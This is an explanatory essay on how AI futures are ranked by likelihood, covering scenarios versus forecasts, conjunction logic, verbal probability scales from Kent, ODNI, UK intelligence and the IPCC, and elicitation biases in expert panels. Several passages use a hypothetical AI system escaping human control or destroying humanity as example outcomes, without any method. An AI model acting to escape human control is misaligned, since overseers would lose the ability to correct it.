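# Ranking AI futures by how likely they are

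## Scenarios, forecasts and likelihood tiers

People who write about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) often sort possible futures by how likely they think each one is. They usually group them into a few classes, called likelihood tiers, ranging from "near-certain" through "likely" to "speculative". Such a ranking is appealing largely because an official deciding what to prepare for can take it in at a glance.

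Ranking AI futures draws on two older practices, scenario writing and forecasting. Planners in armed forces, oil companies and climate research have long written scenarios, stories about how the future might unfold, to test their plans. Forecasters attach probabilities to events and later check how accurate they were. People who rank AI futures tend to take their items from scenario writers and their vocabulary of likelihood from forecasters, but the two are harder to combine than they appear in a tidy list.

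AI futures now appear in four main kinds of document. Governments and intergovernmental bodies publish sets of scenarios, such as the five in the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) or the four in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) for the OECD. Single narratives tell one story in detail, as AI 2027 by the AI Futures Project does until it splits into two alternative endings. Expert panels answer questions in repeated rounds, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* presents answers from one of them, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Lists of dated predictions give a probability for each item, as in Khoja's *AI and Its Consequences*, where the questions come largely from users of Manifold, a prediction market.

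### What would show each one wrong

A scenario describes one way the future could go, usually by joining many events into a single account. Its author claims that the account is plausible and coherent. Later events can hardly refute that claim, because the scenario was offered as one possibility among several, not as a prediction. The Government Office for Science says this about its own five scenarios and adds that the real future will include elements of all of them. A flaw in the account itself can show a scenario to be wrong, such as two events that cannot both happen or a step that was already impossible when the author wrote it down. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, eliminated some of its candidate scenarios in roughly this way. It rejected futures with an escalating US–China race but no automation of AI research, because it judged that governments would probably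 not race so hard without the gains from automation. That is a judgement about plausibility, which is a weaker reason to reject a scenario than a contradiction.

A forecast is a probability attached to an outcome that is clear enough for someone to check later. The rule for checking it is called the resolution criterion, and its wording matters. Without one, two honest judges could disagree about whether the same prediction came true. In a comment on jessicata's *2025 in AI predictions*, a compiled list, one reader discussed a prediction for late 2026 or early 2027 that compared AI with Nobel Prize winners. The reader wrote that it sounded like a promise of Nobel-level discoveries, but that the people who made it meant only tasks a prize winner could finish in hours or days, or perhaps weeks.

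Even a well-defined forecast rarely falls to a single event. Outcomes with a true probability of 70% fail to happen three times in ten, so one failure proves little. Only forecasts of 0% and 100% can go wrong at one stroke. For everything in between the test is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often such outcomes occur: of all the things that a forecaster put at 70%, about 70% should happen. For advanced AI that test has little to work on so far. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's weaknesses. (Language models drafted most of the review's text and human researchers checked it.)

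How to test a likelihood tier depends on whether the author defines it with numbers. If "likely" means 60% to 80%, placing an item in that tier is a coarse forecast, and readers can check the tier's calibration. Once enough items have resolved, between 60% and 80% of the "likely" ones should have happened. If the author gives no numbers, readers can still make a weaker check, whether items in higher tiers came true more often than items in lower ones. Neither check works for scenarios with no resolution criteria, because nobody can settle which of them came true.

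Scenarios and forecasts can appear together without confusion. The Foresight Institute published two detailed futures, one built on controllable AI tools and one on decentralised, defensive technology, and partnered with the forecasting platform Metaculus on separate questions about milestones in each. Readers can therefore judge the forecasts separately from the stories. Sarma and colleagues recommend a looser approach, using forecasts of advanced AI the way defence planners use scenarios, as contingencies to prepare for even when the odds look low. That is sound advice for contingency planning, but it isn't a reason to believe the odds.

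### Four invented futures

The following list is an illustration for working through the logic. It is nobody's forecast.

- **A.** AI does more kinds of work in 2030 than in 2026.
- **B.** AI does most software engineering by 2030.
- **C.** B holds, and AI also runs AI research without human direction by 2030.
- **D.** C holds, and such a system escapes human control by 2030.

C and D are conjunctions, claims that several things all happen. A conjunction is never more probable than any one of its parts, because every future in which all the parts happen is also a future in which each of them does. D implies C and C implies B, so

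P(D) ≤ P(C) ≤ P(B).

Nobody needs to know anything about AI to write that line. Evidence matters only for the distances, and the way to express a distance is a conditional probability, the probability of one thing given that another is the case. The probability of C equals the probability of B multiplied by the probability of C given B, and the same rule leads from C to D. Two imaginary forecasters, Ana and Ben, can agree on the order and on almost nothing else:

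| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| B | 90% | 50% |
| C | 80% | 5% |
| D | 60% | 0.5% |
| C, given B | 89% | 10% |
| D, given C | 75% | 10% |

Ana thinks the world is in an emergency and Ben does not, yet both rank B above C above D. Their rankings don't show how much more likely they think each outcome is than the next. To argue about those gaps, they would need information from outside the rankings, such as a base rate, which is how often an outcome has occurred among comparable past cases. For instance, they might ask how often a machine that took over most of one trade went on to take over the research behind it.

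B does not strictly imply A. If AI already did most software engineering in 2026, it could still do so in 2030 without adding any new kind of work. A ranks first because of the evidence for it and because so little has to happen for it to come true.

### How vagueness buys certainty

A comes true if AI does just one more kind of work, anywhere and at any quality. The rule that orders B, C and D also implies that removing detail from a claim never lowers its probability. An author can therefore easily produce a claim for the "near-certain" tier by widening it until almost every future fits, or by shortening its time range until little has time to change. An example of a short-range claim is that some AI system next spring will beat this autumn's best on some test.

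The first key finding of the Government Office for Science is that "AI capabilities will continue to increase." The Office adds that even in a significant slowdown, gains could come from new ways of integrating AI and turning it into products. Hobbs and colleagues consider it plausible that progress stalls by 2030, and in their scenario people also keep building applications on existing systems. The finding could therefore hold even if the most advanced systems stopped improving.

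Claims like A are safe, and they have some use in answering anyone who is planning for AI to go away. They don't help in choosing between preparing for B and preparing for D, because A is likely to be true in either case. They also carry little information. Learning that a 99% claim came true yields about 0.014 bits of information, compared with 1 bit for a 50% claim and 3.3 bits for a 10% claim. Making A more specific makes it less likely. For example, "By 2030 most American insurers settle routine claims with no human involved" can be checked, but it would need an argument to stay in the top tier.

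People do not always choose the safe answer. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked people for ranges that they were 90% confident would contain the answers to questions about AI in 2027. One question asked what share of the other participants in a well-known programming contest the best AI system would have beaten. Anyone could have entered 0 to 100 and been certain of being right, but people gave ranges so narrow that, on this question, no possible result falls within more than half of them. Vague lists have the opposite flaw, which is harder to notice because nothing on them ever turns out false.

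### Sharing out 100%

Dividing 100% among a set of scenarios makes sense only if three conditions hold. The scenarios must not overlap, so that no more than one can come true. They must cover every possibility, so that at least one does. And they must describe the same date, since a world that fits one scenario in 2030 may fit another in 2040.

*Five Worlds of AI*, by the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak, offers a set of scenarios that meets none of the three conditions. In AI-Fizzle, progress stalls. In Futurama, AI brings a revolution on the scale of the industrial one, with mostly good results, while in AI-Dystopia similar technology has bad results. In Singularia, self-improving AIs look after humanity, and in Paperclipalypse they destroy it. Aaronson and Barak acknowledge that people might disagree about whether a given future is Futurama or AI-Dystopia, that humanity might end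 up in a mixture of worlds or in none of the five, and that it might move from one to another over time. When John Preskill asked in the comments where the world of cyborgs was, Aaronson placed it in Singularia, AI-Dystopia or Futurama, depending on whether one regards life as a cyborg as heaven, hell or neither.

Aaronson and Barak declined to give probabilities for their five AI worlds, but forecasters on Metaculus did. In one snapshot of *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024), 230 forecasters gave Futurama 27.1%, AI-Dystopia 24.7%, Singularia 20%, Paperclipalypse 16.5% and AI-Fizzle 11.8%, which add up to 100% apart from rounding. The question sets a common date of 1 January 2050, but overlaps and gaps between the worlds are harder to remove. Asking which world fits best would assign every future to one of the five. But 11.8% would then be the chance that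 AI-Fizzle is the closest fit, which differs from the chance that AI fizzles as the essay describes.

A commenter on *Five Worlds of AI by Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak*, a discussion page on the forum LessWrong, raised a related difficulty. Each name covers a collection of worlds but comes from the one Aaronson and Barak consider most typical. Any percentage applies to the whole collection, so the vivid story about one of its worlds must be less probable, usually by a lot.

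Scenario writers come closer to a proper division of possible futures when they build from a grid. The World Economic Forum's *Here are four ways AI and talent trends could reshape jobs* (2026) crosses two axes, AI advancement and workforce readiness, to produce four job futures. With a clear cut-off on each axis, every possible 2030 would fall into exactly one of the four. The OECD classification by Hobbs and colleagues (progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates) also comes close because it uses a single scale and a single year, but it assigns no probabilities to the classes.

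CFG began with a much finer grid. Its staff chose nine yes-or-no parameters, among them whether AI can at least triple the speed of AI research and whether a binding multilateral safety agreement exists. These give 2⁹ = 512 combinations, exactly one of which is true on any given date, so CFG could have assigned them probabilities that summed to 100%. It then discarded the combinations it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. Removing a truly inconsistent combination leaves the total at 100%, because its probability is zero, but removing a possible one as irrelevant lowers the total. CFG left out futures with powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and no large-scale misuse. It did so "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse mattered more for policy and the set had to stay small. The result, CFG's *The future of AI*, has five scenarios with ten endings.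 The two endings in which progress plateaus stop in 2029, while a story of lost control runs to 2032. The ten endings are still suitable for stress-testing a policy, but they are not a complete set of mutually exclusive outcomes whose probabilities sum to 100%.

Claims that fail the conditions can still be ranked. B, C and D are nested, so C can come true only if B does, and D only if C does. Ana's figures for the three add up to 230%, which is not the probability of any event because it includes the probability of D three times. Read as 2.3, the sum is the number of the three claims that Ana should expect to come true. To get shares that add up to 100%, she has to subtract, which gives 10% for no B, 10% for B without C, 20% for C without D, and 60% for D. When two claims overlap only in part, such as AI doing most software engineering and AI doing most legal work, logic alone does not determine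 which is more likely. The chance that at least one comes true is the sum of their probabilities minus the chance that both do.

Dates nest in the same way. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. These figures add up to 150% because AGI by 2027 also counts as AGI by 2034 and by 2045. Subtracting gives a 25% chance each that AGI arrives by 2027, between 2027 and 2034, between 2034 and 2045, and later or never. Any forecaster would have to rank the three claims in the same order, so only the spacing between them reflects Alexander's opinion about AI.

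## What "near-certain" and "speculative" say

Alexander gave his odds on AGI as percentages, but people who sort AI futures into tiers mostly use words. An author can use such a word to mean how probable an outcome is, how good the evidence for that probability is (usually called confidence), or merely that the outcome is possible.

"Near-certain" and "likely" describe how probable a claim is. "Speculative" usually starts out describing a claim that rests on conjecture, and then comes to suggest that the claim is improbable. A list that runs from "near-certain" through "likely" to "speculative" therefore switches from measuring probability to measuring evidence, and some claims have no single correct place on it. For example, an outcome with a probability of 70% and thin evidence is both likely and speculative, while one with a probability of 5% and thousands of past cases behind it is neither.

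### Different kinds of 5%

Two invented claims are each given a 5% probability. The first is that a data centre of a common design will lose power next year. Operators have records covering a combined 2,000 years of running such centres, with a power loss in 100 of those years, which gives 5%. The second is that a company that lets AI agents run its payroll unchecked will suffer a serious fraud by those agents within a year. No company in this example has tried it, and a panel chose 5% after discussing it.

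Anyone offered a single bet at fixed odds should treat the two claims alike. But low confidence in a probability means, in practice, that a little new evidence would change it a lot. Suppose ten more cases of each come in, and the bad outcome happens in three of each ten. The data-centre figure becomes 103 out of 2,010, which is still about 5%. For the payroll claim, suppose the panel gave its opinion as much weight as 20 observed cases, one of them a fraud. The three new frauds raise the figure to 4 out of 30, or about 13%. If none of the ten companies had suffered a fraud, it would have dropped to 1 out of 30, or about 3%.

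A 5% estimate can also reflect doubt about whether an outcome is possible. Suppose the outcome depends on a technique that may not work. An author who sees a 10% chance that the technique can work, and a 50% chance of the outcome if it can, arrives at 5%. Proof that the technique cannot work would lower the estimate to zero, while a working demonstration would raise it to 50%.

A list could label any of these claims "speculative" or "unlikely", but the right response to each is different. An insurer could already price the risk of the power cuts, while the payroll claim needs a cautious trial and the untested technique needs a feasibility study.

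"Plausible" is vaguer still, somewhere between possible and probable. Jim Skea chairs the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. He said the upper end of the emissions range in an older set of climate model runs was "no longer considered plausible", partly because of progress in clean energy, according to the Pacific news service PINA. Emissions that high are still physically possible, but somebody has judged them too unlikely to be worth modelling, without putting a number on the probability.

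### A serious possibility

A famous attempt to give probability words fixed meanings began with a misunderstanding. In March 1951 a US intelligence estimate concluded that a Soviet bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for the estimate, what odds he had in mind. As Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), he answered about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the planner, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him what odds they had meant, and their answers ran from 20% to 80%.

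Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a table of odds. They first tried to attach a number to each of 11 phrases, but decided that their evidence could never support such fine distinctions. They then started from the numbers instead and kept five classes, from "almost certain" (93%, give or take about 6) down to "almost certainly not" (7%, give or take about 5).

They set "possible" apart from all five. Kent wanted analysts to keep that word for important outcomes that are neither certain nor impossible and for which nobody can honestly give odds. He also banned adjectives in front of it, as in "serious possibility" and "distinct possibility". His example was a race with ten horses, where it is possible that any horse will win, however poor its chances. But there is evidence for quoting odds on a race, so the analyst should quote them.

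Kent hoped that the word "possible", used by itself, would alert readers that they needed a contingency plan. He added that readers would stop heeding it if analysts kept using it for possibilities of little consequence. Readers could easily come to ignore a long "speculative" tier in a list of AI futures for the same reason.

Kent also described a case in which a customer insisted on figures that no evidence could support. His office had to produce tables showing how a foreign power might divide a future stock of nuclear material among weapons that did not exist yet. The analysts called the figures assumptions for planning and printed a warning in red across the tables in case somebody separated them from the text.

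### Four scales

Kent never got his table into the back of every estimate, but official scales came later. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, prescribes seven terms in *Analytic Standards* (ICD 203, 2015). British analysts use a "probability yardstick", which the UK government sets out in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). For climate science, Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues defined another seven terms in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (2010).

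| Kent | ODNI | UK government | Mastrandrea and colleagues (IPCC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain: 87–99% | Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: 95% to under 100% | Virtually certain: 99–100% |
| | Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: 80–90% | Very likely: 90–100% |
| Probable: 63–87% | Likely: 55–80% | Likely: 55–75% | Likely: 66–100% |
| Chances about even: 40–60% | Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: 40% to under 50% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
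| Probably not: 20–40% | Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: 25–35% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
| | Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: 10–20% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
| Almost certainly not: 2–12% | Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0 to 5% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |

The same word often stands for different probabilities. An outcome with a 15% chance is "very unlikely" to a US intelligence analyst but only "unlikely" to an IPCC author. An outcome with a 60% chance is "likely" on both intelligence scales but "about as likely as not" on the IPCC's. The threshold for "almost certain" was 87% for Kent and is 95% for his successors.

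The scales also differ in whether their classes meet, leave gaps or overlap. ODNI's classes meet end to end. The UK government leaves gaps, so an analyst who thinks the chance is 7% or 22% has to choose between the terms on either side, and an exact 50% has no term at all. The IPCC's classes overlap, since everything that is "very likely" is also "likely". Mastrandrea and colleagues state that "likely" can mean anything from 66% to 100%. Under that rule a scientist can correctly call a 97% outcome "likely", though few readers would expect that.

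### Likelihood and confidence on separate scales

All three official schemes keep the strength of the evidence separate from the probability. For the IPCC, Mastrandrea and colleagues define five levels of confidence, from "very low" to "very high", based on the evidence and on how well the evidence and the experts agree. They warn authors not to read confidence as a probability, and forbid them to use "about as likely as not" to mean that nobody knows.

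The two scales are linked, because IPCC authors should normally give an event's likelihood only when confidence in it is high or very high. Where agreement is low and evidence limited, they should report only that. The data-centre claim would therefore be rated "very unlikely", while the payroll claim would get no likelihood, only a note that the evidence is limited. An author following these rules would not put the two claims in the same tier, even though both have a probability of 5%.

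ODNI forbids analysts to combine a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. A phrase such as "high confidence that an attack is unlikely" makes it hard to tell how likely the attack is. British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, based on their information, how rigorously they examined it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. The UK government notes that confidence can also show how susceptible a judgement is to change. An estimate of 5% based on 2,000 cases is less likely to change much with new evidence than the same estimate based on a conversation.

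Having two scales does not ensure that people use them well. According to the National Intelligence University, the October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction was among the estimates that used confidence language without explaining it. Partly because of that estimate, Congress passed a law in 2004 requiring reviews of whether intelligence products express uncertainty properly. In climate science, *Confident, likely, or both*, an analysis of three IPCC special reports, recounts complaints that authors had applied the scales inconsistently and that the distinctions between the scales remained unclear.

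### What readers make of the words

Wark's survey, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, was published alongside Kent's essay. It found general agreement on what "probable" means but much disagreement about most other terms. The psychologist David Budescu later ran experiments on whether an official definition helps.

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, recruited 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community. Each volunteer read 13 sentences taken or adapted from the IPCC's 2007 report, such as one stating that heat waves will "very likely" become more frequent. For each sentence, they gave their best estimate of the probability the IPCC meant, and the lowest and highest probabilities they thought it could have meant. One group saw only the words. A second group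 could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. A third saw the IPCC's numerical range next to each probability term, and a fourth saw a narrower range inside the IPCC's.

Volunteers read the IPCC's probability words as closer to 50% than the IPCC defines them. A quarter of them took "very likely", which the IPCC defines as above 90%, to mean less than 70%. The table of definitions helped only a little. Among people who saw no numbers in the sentences, the median estimate was 33% for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely". When the sentences included numbers, the medians were 24% and 17%, and the share of best estimates outside the IPCC's range fell from 53% to 41%.

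The IPCC's terms have an obvious order, yet 64% of the volunteers who saw no numbers in the text gave a stronger term a lower probability than a weaker one at least once. Including numbers in the text reduced that share to 50%. This is the most important finding for a ranking, because a tiered list conveys little besides the order of its items.

Some of the confusion may come from grammar. Several of the low-probability sentences contained a double negative, such as the claim that heat waves are very unlikely not to become more frequent. Smithson, Budescu and colleagues (2011), in *Never Say "Not"*, reanalysed the answers and found that negative wording made people's judgements worse. This also counts against words like "unlikely" and "improbable", which contain a negative.

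People also gave "likely" higher numbers in a sentence about "the most extreme hot nights" than in one about a sea level rise of a stated size. Budescu and colleagues suspect that the vagueness of the event affected how people read the word, although they note that the sentences differed in other ways too. They advise authors to attach probabilities mainly to events they have defined precisely. For AI futures, that means writing the resolution criterion before choosing the tier.

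The same pattern appeared outside that American university town. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, summarises a larger study that he and three colleagues published in 2014, with almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. In every sample, people took the statements to be closer to 50% than the IPCC authors intended. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, most people read "very likely" as around 70%.

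This time everyone had at least the table of definitions, and half of the design tested the effect of also putting the numbers in the sentence. With the numbers added, the share of estimates that fitted the IPCC's definition rose from 19% to 37% for "very likely" and from 16% to 32% for "very unlikely". These gains are large, but more than six in ten estimates still didn't fit, even with words like "greater than 90%" in the sentence. Perhaps some people gave their own opinion about the climate instead of the authors'. Estimates also drift towards the middle because someone who is unsure about a number near 100% has far more room to guess too low than too high.

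Budescu thinks the definitions are partly at fault, because the IPCC puts "very likely" and "very unlikely" much nearer the ends of the scale than ordinary speakers do. He and other colleagues derived new boundaries from how Americans use the words in daily life, then tested them on the British and Australian answers. About 40% of those answers fitted the new boundaries, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. He recommends categories that do not overlap and a numerical range beside each probability term every time it appears.

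None of these experiments tested "near-certain" or "speculative" in a list of AI futures. If the same drift occurs there, readers will think the top tier is less likely, and the bottom tier more likely, than the author meant.

### The case for words

The UK government uses words because most intelligence judgements don't rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would make them look more precise than they are. A vague word can also allow for disagreement among authors, which a single number would hide, as Budescu and colleagues acknowledge. Words are quick to read, and most people find them more natural than numbers. Kent called his opponents the "poets", and the one argument of theirs he could not answer was that many readers are poets too, so a writer who labours over the exact term may get nothing across to them. He deplored this but accepted that it was true.

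An opinion writer in The Cipher Brief, a national-security news site, objects to the seven-point US scale on practical grounds. The writer calls it cumbersome and argues that a customer would have known enough on learning that something was "likely, and more than probable". But ODNI treats "likely" and "probable" as the same thing, which weakens the argument. The writer also calls analysts "quite unlikely" to use the official terms, then adds in brackets that this means less than 30% of the time, which suggests the words weren't clear enough without a number.

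A range addresses the worry about false precision better than a word does. "10% to 30%" implies no more precision than "unlikely", and readers won't mistake it for 45%. They also notice how wide the range is. In the 2009 experiment, people who saw narrower ranges gave narrower ranges for what the authors might have meant. Budescu and colleagues suspect that words alone often suggest more imprecision than the scientists intended, because readers disagree more about what a term means than the scientists do about the climate.

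Replacing percentages with words loses useful information if forecasters can tell a 60% chance from a 75% chance. Friedman, Baker and colleagues tested this in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), using 888,328 forecasts from a tournament on world politics. They replaced each percentage with a single value for the verbal class it fell into, including classes that US intelligence analysts use, and scored the forecasts again. Accuracy fell consistently, and the loss did not depend on extreme forecasts, short time horizons or the choice of scoring rule.

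A little algebra shows who has most to lose. The Brier score, a common measure of error, is the squared gap between a forecast and what happened, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. If an outcome has a true probability p and the forecaster states q, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (p − q)².

If an outcome's true probability is p and a forecaster states q, the expected squared error is an unavoidable p(1 − p) plus (p − q)² for stating the wrong number. Suppose a forecaster correctly puts an outcome at 78%, and an editor replaces the figure with 67.5%, the midpoint of ODNI's "likely" range. That adds 0.011 to an unavoidable 0.172, an increase of about 6%. But the change loses no such information if the forecaster's 78% predictions come true no more often than their 68% ones. In Friedman and colleagues' data, rounding reduced accuracy most for superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually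 accurate forecasts on short-run questions.

So verbal classes lose information when good forecasters answer questions like those in the tournament. Because the tournament's questions resolved within a few years, it can't show whether anyone can make such fine distinctions about AI in 2045. Coarse classes may be all that an honest author can offer for that date. That is a reason to use wide ranges, but it doesn't solve the problem of readers misunderstanding the words.

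According to a CIA article, the Defense Intelligence Agency began experimenting in January 1976 with percentages to express likelihood in two of its major product lines. Nearly four decades later, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence still prescribed words for this purpose.

### Under 5%

Grouping probabilities does little harm in the middle of a scale. ODNI's "roughly even chance" runs from 45% to 55%, so its highest value is only about 1.2 times its lowest. But a class called "under 5%" extends down to zero, so it groups 4% with 0.004%, although one is a thousand times the other. Ben, the imaginary forecaster, gave an AI system's escape from human control a 0.5% chance. If he sorted it into that class, his forecast would get the same label as forecasts of 4.9% and one in a million.

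The difference can reverse a decision. Suppose a $1 million safeguard would prevent a $1 billion loss. If the loss has a 4% chance of happening, the expected loss is $40 million and the safeguard is well worth buying, but if the chance is 0.004%, the expected loss is $40,000 and the safeguard costs 25 times what it saves on average. A planner who knows only that the outcome is "under 5%" or "speculative" can't tell which case applies.

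Official scales differ in whether they separate 4% from 0.004%. The UK yardstick calls both a "remote chance". ODNI's scale starts at 1%, so it has no term for 0.004%. The IPCC's scale calls 4% "very unlikely" and 0.004% "exceptionally unlikely", but the latter term also covers both 0.9% and 0.0009%. The Brier score barely penalizes confusing such probabilities. Stating 4% for something with a true probability of 0.004% adds only 0.0016 to the expected score, so a forecaster can do well in a tournament and still estimate the chances of rare disasters badly.

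The top tier has the same flaw in reverse. "Near-certain" means above 95%, so it covers both 96% and 99.996%, which correspond to failure rates of 4% and 0.004%. The difference may not matter much for one assumption, but it does for a plan that rests on 20 independent assumptions. If each has a 96% chance of holding, there is only a 44% chance that all of them hold. If each has a 99.996% chance, that rises to 99.9%.

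Because risk depends on consequences as well as probability, Mastrandrea and colleagues encourage IPCC authors to describe the least probable outcomes at both ends of the range, with numbers where they can. Words for low probabilities also tend to sound dismissive. Kent noticed this even with a 30% chance, which he considered highly significant when the subject is important. He wrote that calling such an outcome "improbable" would probably convey a much more negative attitude than the analyst intended.

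Perhaps nobody can tell 4% from 0.004% for an event that has never happened, and people may give much smaller chances when asked for odds than when asked for a percentage. But an author who is that unsure can write "between 0.001% and 5%, on limited evidence". From that range, a planner can see that the safeguard might be a bargain or a waste, and that it may be worth paying to find out which. A planner who reads only "speculative" has to guess whether the author meant a small chance or a poorly known one.

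## Asking people how likely a scenario is

Numerical probabilities for AI futures, such as "5%", often come from a panel of people answering questions. Getting probabilities from people is called elicitation. Whoever runs an elicitation has to choose whom to ask, describe the futures, word the question, decide how to score the answers, and combine them into one figure. Each of these choices can change the published number even if nobody's beliefs change.

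The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) ran into this problem with one of its first questions. In the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, asked about slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) first reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one a 28% chance. The institute later corrected both statements because it had not asked the panelists for probabilities.

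### Whom to ask

The panel has 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The institute also surveyed 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 14% among superforecasters, 23% among experts and 26% among the public, so the choice of group could nearly double the reported figure.

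People who accept an invitation also differ from people who ignore it. Of the experts Murphy and colleagues invited, 14% had ties to effective altruism (a movement concerned with directing resources to where they improve the world most), compared with 28% of those who answered. Employees of leading AI labs were 18% of the invited experts but 8% of those who answered. The researchers weighted the answers to make the panel resemble the invitation list, which hardly changed the results.

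Weighting often has little effect on the average, even when groups give quite different answers. Suppose experts with ties to effective altruism answer 35% on average and everyone else answers 20%. If the first group makes up 28% of the panel, the overall average is 24.2%. Weighting that group down to 12% lowers the average to 21.8%, a change of only 2.4 points.

Weights can correct only for traits that somebody recorded. In 2022, the institute's Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament asked experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity. A commenter on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the institute's post about the results, noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The commenter suspected that the experts who agreed to spend months debating these threats with strangers were unusually open to strange ideas and therefore gave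 higher risk estimates. This remains a guess because nobody measured openness, but if the effect exists, weighting by age or job would not have removed it.

Turnover creates a similar problem when a survey repeats a question, because the average can rise if cautious people leave. In its wave of April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute again asked its panel to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a scale from a commercially successful product (5) to an event like the rise of humans (10). It compared only the 264 experts and superforecasters who had answered both times, so any change in the averages came from people changing their answers. The experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

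### Three stories about 2030

For the 2025 question, panelists read a description of each scenario. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots in some homes can make coffee and load a dishwasher, slowly and with occasional help. In the moderate scenario, AI drafts publishable novels, and taxis drive themselves anywhere a human driver could go. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or beats the best people at nearly everything, including writing prize-winning novels, running companies and fixing the plumbing in an unfamiliar house. The question was about what AI could do cheaply and reliably, whether or not anyone used it that way.

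Each scenario includes so many events that 2030 will almost certainly not match any of them in full. The institute therefore asked panelists which scenario would be the best match and let them decide how much each part should count. One panelist expected rapid progress in most fields but only moderate progress in robotics. Whether that outcome best matches the "rapid" scenario depends on how much weight a person gives to robotics.

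A critic objected that even the slow scenario assumes a lot of progress, and that the institute offered no "none of these" option. They noted that forecasters on Metaculus did not expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032, although that question has more detailed requirements than the slow scenario. A member of the panel's team replied that "best match" covers the missing case, because a future with less progress than the slow scenario is still closer to that scenario than to the other two. He added that some panelists had the opposite complaint, that the slow scenario had already arrived.

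The reply is logically sound, but it changes what the 28% refers to. "Slow" now includes every future that falls short of the slow scenario, down to no progress at all. The same difference between choosing the closest scenario and expecting the world it describes came up with AI-Fizzle. Murphy and colleagues at first summarised the slow scenario as progress that will "plateau at close-to-current levels", even though the scenario includes robots that load dishwashers.

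The reply also does not settle whether the labels influenced people's answers. Someone who sees dishwasher robots labeled "slow" may conclude that sensible people expect at least that much progress. The team had tested versions that also described what AI could already do. Those descriptions might have helped, but a longer survey tires people and introduces other errors.

### Where to cut the list

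People's estimates also depend on how many options the question suggests. Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich showed this in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* (2003) with pairs of questions that have the same correct answer. For example, you could ask how likely Sunday is to be hotter than any other day next week, or how likely it is that the hottest day of the week will be Sunday. The first wording suggests two possibilities, Sunday or not Sunday, and the second suggests seven. People's answers leaned towards one half under the first wording and one seventh under the second.

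In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), Fox and the decision analyst Robert Clemen found the same bias when people divide probability among a list of outcomes. They think people start by giving every outcome an equal share and then adjust too little for what they know. The effect was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis were also prone to it.

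A simple model shows how large the effect could be. An imaginary panelist believes that rapid progress has a 10% chance, but writes down a figure halfway between that belief and an equal share for each option. The panelist writes 30% when the options are "rapid" and "not rapid", about 22% when there are three scenarios, and 17.5% when a fourth is added, such as "less than slow".

Nobody can tell from the published averages how strongly this affected the panel. The experts clearly didn't just split their answer into thirds, since the moderate scenario got about half. On the impact scale they gave the top two of six levels 32% between them in 2025, which is close to the one third that equal shares would give, though that may be a coincidence. The institute could find out by giving a random half of the panel a list with one more option. (Adding detail to a single option can also raise its probability,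 an effect called unpacking, which the next section covers.)

### Tasks or occupations, percent or odds

Two descriptions of what seems to be the same outcome can also get very different answers. In its surveys of AI researchers, the research project AI Impacts has asked some when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when every occupation will be fully automatable. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. But in the autumn 2023 survey, with 2,778 respondents, the combined forecast reached 50% for all tasks in 2047 and for all occupations in 2116. The gap was wider a year earlier, with 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations.

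Different respondents answered the two questions, so no individual had to contradict themselves. Perhaps "every task" makes people think of a list of separate tests, while "every occupation" makes them think of a surgeon or a judge, including the parts of the job that nobody writes down as tasks. Some people also believe an occupation is more than its tasks, which would make the two answers consistent. Either way, changing "task" to "occupation" in the definition of "full automation" could move that entry in a tiered list by 69 years.

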